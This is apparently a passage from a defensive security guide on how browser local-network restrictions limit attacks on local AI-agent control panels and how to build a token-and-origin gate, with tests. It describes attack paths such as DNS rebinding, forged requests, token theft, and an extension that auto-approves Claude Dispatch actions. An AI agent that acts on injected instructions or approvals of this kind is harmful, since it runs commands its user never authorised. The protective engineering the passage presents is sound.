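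Alexey Proskuryakov, a WebKit developer, had made a more basic objection in 2018, in the discussion under Mohanathas's report. He thought it made no sense to ask users whether a site may contact a numbered port "for an unknown reason with unknown consequences". Developers who run agents are more likely than most people to understand the question. But they are also used to websites that connect to local tools, so a hostile page could give them a believable reason to click Allow.

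Once the user agrees, the browser sends the request and the old attacks work again. The prompt is much better than allowing access without asking, but it should not be a panel's only defence.

### The end of the 0.0.0.0 route

The new specification closes the 0.0.0.0 route by classifying that address and its IPv6 equivalent as loopback. Van Ieperen tried both addresses and could not get around the permission check with either.

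The WHATWG's standard for browser requests is due to block every request to 0.0.0.0. The local network specification would then no longer need a rule for that address.

### What happens to DNS rebinding

Local Network Access compares the IP addresses the browser connected to, rather than the host names that DNS rebinding relies on. Gower (2026), in *Classify the real resolved connection IP for Local Network Access on Cocoa*, cites rebinding as the reason to use the connected address in WebKit too.

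In the attack on the example panel, the browser loads `http://attacker.example:8700/` from the attacker's server and records that the page came from a public address. After the attacker changes the DNS answer, the page's script requests `/status` from its own origin, and the browser connects to 127.0.0.1. This address is less public than the recorded one, so the request needs permission. But a page loaded over plain HTTP can't request permission, so the browser blocks the request without showing a prompt that the user could accept by mistake.

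The specification exempts a secure page's requests to its own origin. Rebound requests are same-origin, so those from an attacker's HTTPS page would qualify for the exemption, but the certificate check would then stop the connection to the panel.

Van Ieperen also concludes that the feature stops traditional DNS rebinding. It can't stop rebinding if the second address is also public. APNIC described rebinding to a home router through the router's own public address, which the specification would class as public. A computer can also have a public address, especially with IPv6. The same method could then reach a panel that listens on every interface, if no firewall blocks it, but not one that listens only on 127.0.0.1.

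### Navigation in a whole tab or window

Chrome doesn't apply the check when a whole tab or window goes to a local address. Thompson confirmed that this was outside the feature's scope, so people can still follow a link to their router's settings page without a prompt. For an attacker, this leaves several openings:

- **A GET that changes something.** A hostile page can send the tab to the panel's address, or open that address in a new window.
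- **A form.** Submitting a form is also a navigation. If the example panel accepts plain text, a form can still deliver an instruction to `/run`. The attacker can no longer hide the reply in an invisible frame without triggering a prompt, so the developer may notice the page change, but by then the agent has the instruction.
- **A page that acts on its own URL.** OpenClaw's panel once sent its token to whatever gateway a link named. Opening that link was a navigation, and the panel's page then connected from a loopback address to a public one, which needs no permission.

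Navigation may also make DNS rebinding possible again. Van Ieperen cites a report to Chromium's developers of a rebinding attack that opens a new window, but did not test it. Judging by the specification, the attack could work because the browser records the new window's page as coming from loopback if the window loads after the address has changed. That page still shares an origin with the attacker's first page, so the first page can read it. The new window makes the attack easier to notice.

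A separate navigation flaw, CVE-2026-5881, let a crafted page bypass the restrictions in Chrome versions before 147.0.7727.55. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5881* (2026) rates its severity 6.5 out of 10. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5881* (2026), a researcher reported the flaw on 22 October 2025, and it also affected Edge. Tenable's *CVE-2026-5881* (2026) links it to Chromium issue 454162508, while the new-window report is issue 475274565, so the fix for this flaw doesn't show that the new-window attack was also stopped.

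Sites could also avoid the check by using Background Fetch, a function for long downloads. Google has since included a fix in the changes for Chrome 154.

### Pages that don't count as public

The check protects loopback addresses from public pages. The specification exempts pages that come from a loopback address, on the grounds that software on the user's machine is already in a privileged position. A script injected into an unfinished website at `http://localhost:3000` can therefore contact the panel on port 8700 without a prompt, and only the panel's own checks can block the request.

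Chrome treats a file opened from disk the same way, according to Thompson. A developer who downloads an HTML file and double-clicks it gives its scripts the same freedom.

A proxy can make a public site look local because Chrome classifies a page by the address of the proxy that delivered it, as the specification explains. Some developers send their browser's traffic through a debugging proxy on their own computer. Every site loaded through that proxy would count as loopback and would not need permission to contact the panel.

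A hostile page can also come from the local network, for example as the login page of a hotel's Wi-Fi. Thompson and MDN say that a local site needs permission to contact a loopback address. According to the specification, however, Chrome so far enforces the rule only for public sites, and Wi-Fi login pages remain a risk. It is safer to assume that Chrome doesn't ask for permission when the page comes from the local network.

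### Automated and embedded browsers

The prompt is meant for a person watching the browser, but an agent's headless browser has no window to show it in. The program that controls the browser may be able to grant the permission in advance, and a developer might do this so that the agent can test a local website. Any hostile page the agent visited could then use the same permission.

Browsers built into other programs can also be out of date. In *Inability to access site settings in Cursor Browser*, a post on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, a user listed the components of a January 2026 version. It contained Chromium 138, four versions older than the one in which Google turned the restrictions on by default. The user was complaining that the built-in browser couldn't reach the local network, so something was blocking it. Still, an up-to-date copy of Chrome doesn't show that an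 editor's built-in browser on the same computer is also up to date.

On Android, apps can show web pages through a component called WebView, which always grants the permission, according to Thompson.

### Which attacks on agent tools still work

Chrome 153 reached users in September 2026, according to Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026). The table shows how the rules above apply in Chrome 153 or later when the developer still runs a vulnerable version of the tool, the hostile page comes from a public website, and the user hasn't granted permission.

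| Attack | Result in current Chrome |
|---|---|
| MCP Inspector, through a frame or script | Chrome asks first |
| MCP Inspector, by opening the URL in a tab | Still works |
| Claude Code extension | Chrome asks first |
| OpenClaw, stealing the token | Still works |
| OpenClaw, using the token on a loopback gateway | Chrome asks first |
| OpenClaw, guessing the password | Chrome asks first |
| Cline's Kanban | Chrome asks first |
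| AutoGen Studio | Depends on the agent's browser |
| MCP servers and NemoClaw's Ollama, through DNS rebinding | Chrome blocks it, except perhaps in a new window |

These results follow from the specification and Google's descriptions, not from new tests of each attack. MCP Inspector is the worst case because a single GET request could start a program. An attacker can still use a stolen OpenClaw token against a gateway they can reach over the network.

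Firefox 154 should also ask the user before allowing the connections used in the WebSocket attacks, and it should restrict ordinary DNS rebinding. Itach and Luz demonstrated their NemoClaw attack in Firefox on macOS, but they may well have used an older version, because their account appeared in August 2026, only weeks after Mozilla turned the restrictions on for everyone.

In Safari without the new check, a plain HTTP page could still attempt all of these attacks. Browser prompts also don't stop attackers who connect directly to an exposed server, as most recorded attackers of MCP servers did.

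## How to build an agent control panel that a web page cannot use

Browser prompts don't stop every attack, and a panel's author can't choose which browser a developer uses, so the panel itself has to reject hostile requests. The example panel at 127.0.0.1:8700 had no login and checked no headers. It can keep its page and its three routes if every request first goes through one function, the gate, which makes four checks.

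### The gate

```
HOSTS   = 127.0.0.1:8700, localhost:8700
ORIGINS = http://127.0.0.1:8700, http://localhost:8700

gate(request):
1   if Host is not in HOSTS: refuse with 403
2   if there is an Origin and it is not in ORIGINS: refuse with 403
    find the route for this method and path, or refuse with 404
    if the route is public: allow
3   find the client with this token, comparing in constant time,
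      or refuse with 401
4   if the client lacks the route's permission: refuse with 403
    allow
```

The server calls the gate before any other code handles the request, so it checks a WebSocket request before replying with status 101. Lines 1 and 2 test for exact equality. The panel sends no CORS headers.

The panel's page and its script are public because a browser can't send a token when the developer first opens the page. They contain no secrets and nothing about the agent's work. Every other route needs a permission: `read` for `/status` and `/events`, and `run` for `/run`.

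A WebSocket goes through the gate only once, when it opens, but `/events` also carries the developer's replies. So the panel has to check for the `run` permission on each incoming message. Otherwise, a client that is only allowed to watch could approve the agent's commands.

### How each client gets its token

The panel could give out its tokens like this:

1. When it starts, it generates a token from 32 random bytes and writes it to a file that only the developer's account can read. The command-line tool reads the file.
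2. To open the page, the tool uses its token to ask the panel for a ticket, a random value that works once and expires after 30 seconds. It then opens the browser at `http://127.0.0.1:8700/#`, followed by the ticket.
3. The page's script exchanges the ticket for a token of its own and keeps that token in session storage.
4. The script sends its token in the `Authorization` header of each request. It can't add headers to a WebSocket handshake, so for `/events` it gets another ticket and puts it in the URL.

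Line 3 of the gate accepts a ticket only for the exchange and for `/events`. The first ticket comes after the `#` in the address, and browsers don't send that part to the server, so the ticket stays out of the server's logs. It may remain in the browser's history, and other users on the machine may briefly see it in the list of running programs, but it is useless once the page has exchanged it.

Schneider's alternative for WebSockets, sending a token in the first message, also works. The server must then accept the connection before authenticating the client, and ignore everything else until the token arrives.

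Constant-time comparison prevents an attacker from finding a token piece by piece. An ordinary comparison stops at the first character that differs, so a guess with more correct characters at the start takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who could measure this would need at most 16 guesses for each of 64 hexadecimal digits, or 1,024 in all, instead of up to 16<sup>64</sup>. The differences are so small that the attacker would have to repeat each guess many times to detect them. But most programming languages come with a constant-time comparison function, so there is little reason not to use one.

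### Five requests at the gate

| Request | Host | Origin | Token | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's own page sends `POST /run` | `127.0.0.1:8700` | `http://127.0.0.1:8700` | The page's | The gate allows it |
| Command-line tool sends `POST /run` | `127.0.0.1:8700` | None | The tool's | The gate allows it |
| Hostile page forges `POST /run` | `127.0.0.1:8700` | `https://attacker.example` | None | Line 2 refuses it |
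| Hostile page opens `/events` | `127.0.0.1:8700` | `https://attacker.example` | None | Line 2 refuses it |
| Rebound page sends `GET /status` | `attacker.example:8700` | None | None | Line 1 refuses it |

Line 3 would also have blocked all three attacks. The first two lines are still worth keeping because tokens leak, and because a page that fails the Origin check can't use the server to test guesses at the token.

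The command-line tool passes line 2 because it sends no Origin header. Valsorda's rule would accept such a request without further checks, but here the request still needs a token.

A hostile page can also load `/status` as an image from 127.0.0.1. That request has the right Host and no Origin, so only line 3 stops it. The panel could also check Sec-Fetch-Site on routes that aren't public and refuse any value except `same-origin` and `none`.

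### What each defence stops

The table applies to a panel that has strict CORS settings and checks tokens on WebSockets too, and to a hostile page that a current version of Chrome has loaded from a public website. The last column is for a program that another user runs on the same computer.

| Defence | Forged POST | Hijacked WebSocket | Rebound page | Program in another account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
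| Listening only on 127.0.0.1 | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Random port | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows |
| Accepting only JSON | Stops | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Host allowlist | Misses | Misses | Stops | Misses |
| Fixed list of origins | Stops | Stops | Stops POST and WebSocket, misses GET | Misses |
| Anti-forgery token in the panel's page | Stops | Stops | Misses | Misses |
| Login with a `SameSite=Strict` cookie | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops, unless the program has received the cookie |
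| Secret token from outside the page | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Limit on failed logins | Slows guessing | Slows guessing | Slows guessing | Slows guessing |
| Browser permission prompt | Asks first, misses a form in a whole tab | Asks first | Stops, except perhaps in a new window | Misses |

The cookie protects less if the hostile script is on another localhost port, because the browser then attaches the cookie to the script's requests. Listening only on 127.0.0.1 stops none of the attacks in the table, but it blocks connections from other computers, which none of the browser checks can do.

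For WebSockets, MITRE recommends both an Origin check and a random anti-forgery token. Adding a Host allowlist would cover the first three columns. Covering the last column requires a secret that the other program can't get by fetching the panel's page.

### Rules from past failures

The example panel's gate ignores two things that OpenClaw used: the address a connection comes from and the client's own statement of what kind of program it is. The gate treats a client as the command-line tool only if it has the tool's token. OpenClaw has since narrowed its exemption for loopback connections. Its gateway no longer treats a request as local if the headers show that a proxy forwarded it. With token or password login, the gateway also rejects requests from a proxy on the same machine unless the user has configured that proxy.

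New routes should be closed by default. AutoGen Studio skipped the login check for every address under a prefix, and one route there was left open because nobody had added a separate check. The example panel should start only if every route either requires a permission or is explicitly marked public.

A missing token should have the same effect. OpenClaw refuses connections when the user hasn't set up a login. It also won't start with a blank token, an example token copied from its documentation, or the word `undefined` or `null` as the token. Those words can end up in a settings file when a script writes out a variable that has no value.

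GET requests should only read data. MCP Inspector started programs in response to a GET, so a web page could attack it with just a frame. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), part of the MCP specification of 28 July 2026, has since removed the GET stream, so clients send every message by POST.

This also means that a fixed list of allowed origins is now enough to stop a rebound page from calling a server's tools, because browsers always send Origin with a POST. The specification also requires headers such as `Mcp-Method` on each request, to help equipment between client and server route messages. A page on another site can't add such a header without a preflight, so a server that rejects requests without these headers also blocks forged requests. A control panel still needs a Host allowlist because it has GET routes that return private data.

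The panel should never take the name of a program from a request. If it has to start MCP servers, the client can send the ID of a command that the developer saved earlier. Saving a new command is the risky step. Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* requires programs that offer one-click setup of a local server to show the exact command in full, including all its arguments, and to wait for the user's approval. A shortened command could hide the harmful part at the end.

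A control panel should not send a credential to an address taken from a URL, which is how OpenClaw's panel leaked its token. The example page connects only to the server it came from. A content security policy, a response header that limits what a page may load and where it may connect, can enforce this. With `default-src 'self'`, the browser would have blocked the connection that carried OpenClaw's token to the attacker. It would also have blocked connections to a user's own gateway on another machine, so a panel that supports remote gateways has to list the permitted addresses or store a separate token for each one.

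The panel should limit failed logins from loopback connections too. An attacker can get around a simple delay by opening parallel connections, so the panel should also limit how many clients can try to log in at once. A hostile page could deliberately trigger a lockout to keep the developer out. In the example panel, line 2 refuses the page before its guesses count towards the limit.

Changing a safety setting should require more than the usual token. Someone with a stolen OpenClaw token could turn off command approval and the sandbox. The example panel gives neither the page nor the command-line tool permission to change these settings, and the developer must confirm each change in an operating system dialog box. A button on the panel's page would be weaker, because a script that controlled the page could click it. A prompt in the agent's terminal could be answered by anyone able to type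 there, which was the problem with Cline's Kanban.

Narrow permissions also limit the damage from a leak. OpenClaw gives full operator permissions to any client that uses its shared secret over HTTP, even if the client requests fewer. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends starting with low-risk permissions and adding others when a task needs them. The example panel could give a status display on the developer's desktop a token with only the `read` permission.

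### Alternatives to an open port

A script on a web page can't connect to a program that has no network port, such as an MCP server that uses standard input and output. HashiCorp's *MCP server best practices* describes standard input and output as the default for the company's Vault MCP server, which gives agents access to a store of passwords and keys. This setup suits an editor that uses one tool, but only the program that started the server can communicate with it.

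A Unix domain socket lets several programs connect through a path in the file system instead of a port. If the socket is in a folder that only the developer's account can open, other accounts can't connect, even if the server doesn't require a token. The server can also ask the operating system which account is connecting. The Model Context Protocol lists these sockets as an alternative to a token for local servers.

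Windows named pipes are similar but need more care. The default access list lets every account read from a pipe, and a pipe can accept connections from other computers unless the server rejects them. The server should set its own access list and explicitly reject remote connections.

Both ends of the Claude Code extension's connection were ordinary programs, so the extension could have used a socket or a pipe, which web pages cannot connect to.

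The example panel needs a port because its page runs in a browser, but its author could split the panel in two. The agent would listen on a Unix socket, and the command-line tool would connect there. A small web server with the gate would start only when the developer opened the page and stop soon after they closed it. The port would be open for less time, and the agent could refuse some commands from the web server. A desktop application with its own window could avoid the port, but the author would have to build and update it for each operating system.

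### Containers and remote machines

If an agent in a container needs to reach a server outside it, the server can stay on loopback behind a proxy that requires a token, as in NemoClaw's later setup for macOS and Linux. RustSec, a database of flaws in Rust packages, suggests that people who can't upgrade the Rust MCP library use a proxy that refuses requests with unexpected Host headers. On Linux, the developer can also avoid opening a network port by sharing a Unix socket with the container.

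If the panel itself runs in a container, the developer should publish its port only on 127.0.0.1, as with MCP Inspector. The Host and Origin lists have to contain the port number that the browser uses, which may differ from the one inside the container. For example, if the developer publishes port 8700 as 9000, the browser sends `Host: 127.0.0.1:9000`.

A firewall might not protect against a mistake here. OpenClaw warns that traffic to ports published by Docker, a common program for running containers, bypasses the usual firewall rules for incoming connections. Rules for this traffic have to go in a separate list, and IPv6 needs its own copy.

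For a panel on a remote machine, an SSH tunnel is the simplest choice. SSH listens on port 8700 of the developer's laptop and forwards each connection, encrypted, to port 8700 on the remote machine. The browser still sends `Host: 127.0.0.1:8700`, so neither list has to change, and the remote panel can keep listening only on loopback. Every connection through the tunnel reaches the panel from a loopback address, which is another reason not to exempt loopback. Other users of the remote machine can also reach the port, so the panel still needs its token there.

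OpenClaw recommends Tailscale Serve, which gives the user's own devices private access to a gateway that stays on loopback. Tailscale also sends the gateway the user's identity. By default, the gateway checks that identity with the Tailscale program on the same machine, then accepts it instead of a token.

Tailscale authentication shares a weakness with cookies. It identifies the device but not the web page sending the request, so a hostile page in that device's browser could send requests with the user's identity. The gateway relies on its Origin check and device pairing to block these requests. When OpenClaw skipped the Origin check behind a trusted proxy, a page from another origin could get administrator rights this way.

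Opening the panel directly to the office network is the worst of these choices. Over plain HTTP, anyone who can intercept the traffic can read the token.

### Tests a maintainer can automate

Most of the gate can be tested without a browser, because a test client can send whatever headers it likes. The tests should take their list of routes from the server's own code, so that a new route gets the same tests as the old ones. They could cover the following:

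- **Host.** Send every route `attacker.example:8700`, `localhost.attacker.example:8700`, the right name with the wrong port, and no Host at all. The server should refuse each one, even for the public page.
- **Origin.** Send every route, including WebSockets, a foreign origin, `null`, a look-alike domain and `http://localhost:3000`. Repeat this with a valid token and with a client ID that belongs to the command-line tool.
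- **Token.** Leave it out, send an empty one, and send one with the last character missing. Use a ticket twice, and use one after it has expired.
- **Permission.** Send an approval over `/events` with a token that allows only reading.
- **GET.** Send the contents of a `POST /run` by GET, also with the settings that make some web frameworks treat a GET as a POST. The agent should receive nothing.
- **Failed logins.** Send wrong tokens from 127.0.0.1, one after another and in parallel, and check that the limit applies.
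- **Normal use.** Check that the panel's page and the command-line tool still work.

Port numbers are easy to overlook when comparing the Host and Origin headers. When jokemanfire (2026) proposed protection against DNS rebinding for the Rust MCP library, GitHub's automated reviewer, Copilot, suggested a test with `localhost:8080` in Host and `http://localhost:9999` in Origin. A check that compared only hostnames would accept that request.

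The whole set of tests should be run again with the panel listening on 0.0.0.0, behind a proxy and inside a container. Ollama's Host check worked in its default setup and failed only after NemoClaw changed the address. OpenClaw's Origin check had a similar gap behind a proxy.

A few tests need real browsers. In Chrome, Firefox and Safari, a test page on another port can try to reach the panel through a form, an image, a script and a WebSocket. The tester should first grant the page permission to contact the local machine, because the browser's prompt may otherwise block the request and hide a missing check in the panel. Another test should open the panel with another server's address in the URL and confirm that the panel doesn't connect to it.

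The server should also log the Host and Origin headers of each request it refuses, but not the token. Kanban did not record the Origin header.

### What the gate cannot stop

A script injected into the panel's own page passes all four checks, because its requests carry the right Host and Origin headers and it can read the page's token from session storage. The later flaw in MCP Inspector allowed this kind of attack.

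An agent panel is especially exposed to script injection because it displays text the agent has collected from files and websites. The page should show that text as plain text, never as HTML. A content security policy with `script-src 'self'` makes the browser refuse to run scripts written into the page itself, which helps if the panel's code inserts some of the text as HTML by mistake.

Some agents produce small web pages for the user to view. OpenClaw tells users to treat these pages as untrusted and not to let them share an origin with anything privileged, although its gateway serves them from the same port as the control panel. The example panel could show such pages in a sandboxed frame, which gives them the origin `null`. The gate refuses that origin, so a script in the frame couldn't use the panel.

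Another site might also show the panel's real page in an invisible frame and trick the developer into clicking one of its buttons. The request would come from the panel's own page, so the gate would allow it if the page had a token. The header `Content-Security-Policy: frame-ancestors 'none'` stops other sites from framing the page.

Browser extensions are harder to guard against, because users give some of them permission to run scripts on every page. *ThisBash Escape* (Weizman, November 2026) describes an attack using this kind of access on Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to Anthropic's Claude Desktop agent. Dispatch also accepted instructions from a signed-in session on the Claude website. In the test, a script with an extension's access sent instructions through the website as if the user had typed them. Claude's approval requests appeared on the same page, and the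 script clicked "Allow". Claude then installed a package that opened the calculator.

Weizman works for Forever Security, which sells computer protection against this kind of threat, and reported no attacks on real users. Anthropic accepted the report as valid but had already found the problem itself, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026). The researchers said Anthropic planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October. In early November, existing users could still keep it, according to Anthropic's help page.

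Dispatch did not depend on an open local port, but an extension could do the same to the example panel. The extension's script would run on the panel's page with the page's token. A separate browser profile without extensions would prevent this. An operating system dialog box would protect the safety settings, but not ordinary instructions to the agent.

The gate also can't stop malware running under the developer's own account, because the malware can read the token file. A misled agent running under that account can read the file too, unless the developer isolates the agent as Microsoft recommends.

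### The cost to ease of use

Developers have had understandable reasons to leave these checks out. A local panel should work as soon as it starts, and a user who sees an unexplained error may blame the panel.

The four lines don't inconvenience users equally, though. Someone who opens the panel at its usual address never notices the Host and Origin lists. They cause trouble only in less common setups, such as a custom host name or a page served from a different port while someone works on the panel's design. The error message should include the rejected value and the setting that allows it, so that the user adds one entry instead of turning the check off. Showing this to an attacker does no harm, because they already know their own domain name.

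Users do notice the token, because the example panel can't do anything when they open it from a bookmark or in a new tab. Instead of writing the token into the page, as MCP Inspector now does, the panel could show the command that opens a working page. Running it takes the developer a few seconds each time, which seems reasonable for a program that can run commands in their account.

A panel's author who won't accept that drawback should at least use both lists and keep commands out of GET requests. These measures would have stopped the web page attacks on Kanban and on the Claude Code extension. But they would leave the panel open to other accounts on the machine and to any agent that can write its own requests.

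The checks are easiest to add before the first release. Unlike MCP Toolbox, a new panel has no existing installations to break, so its author can start with strict defaults and add exceptions when someone asks for them.
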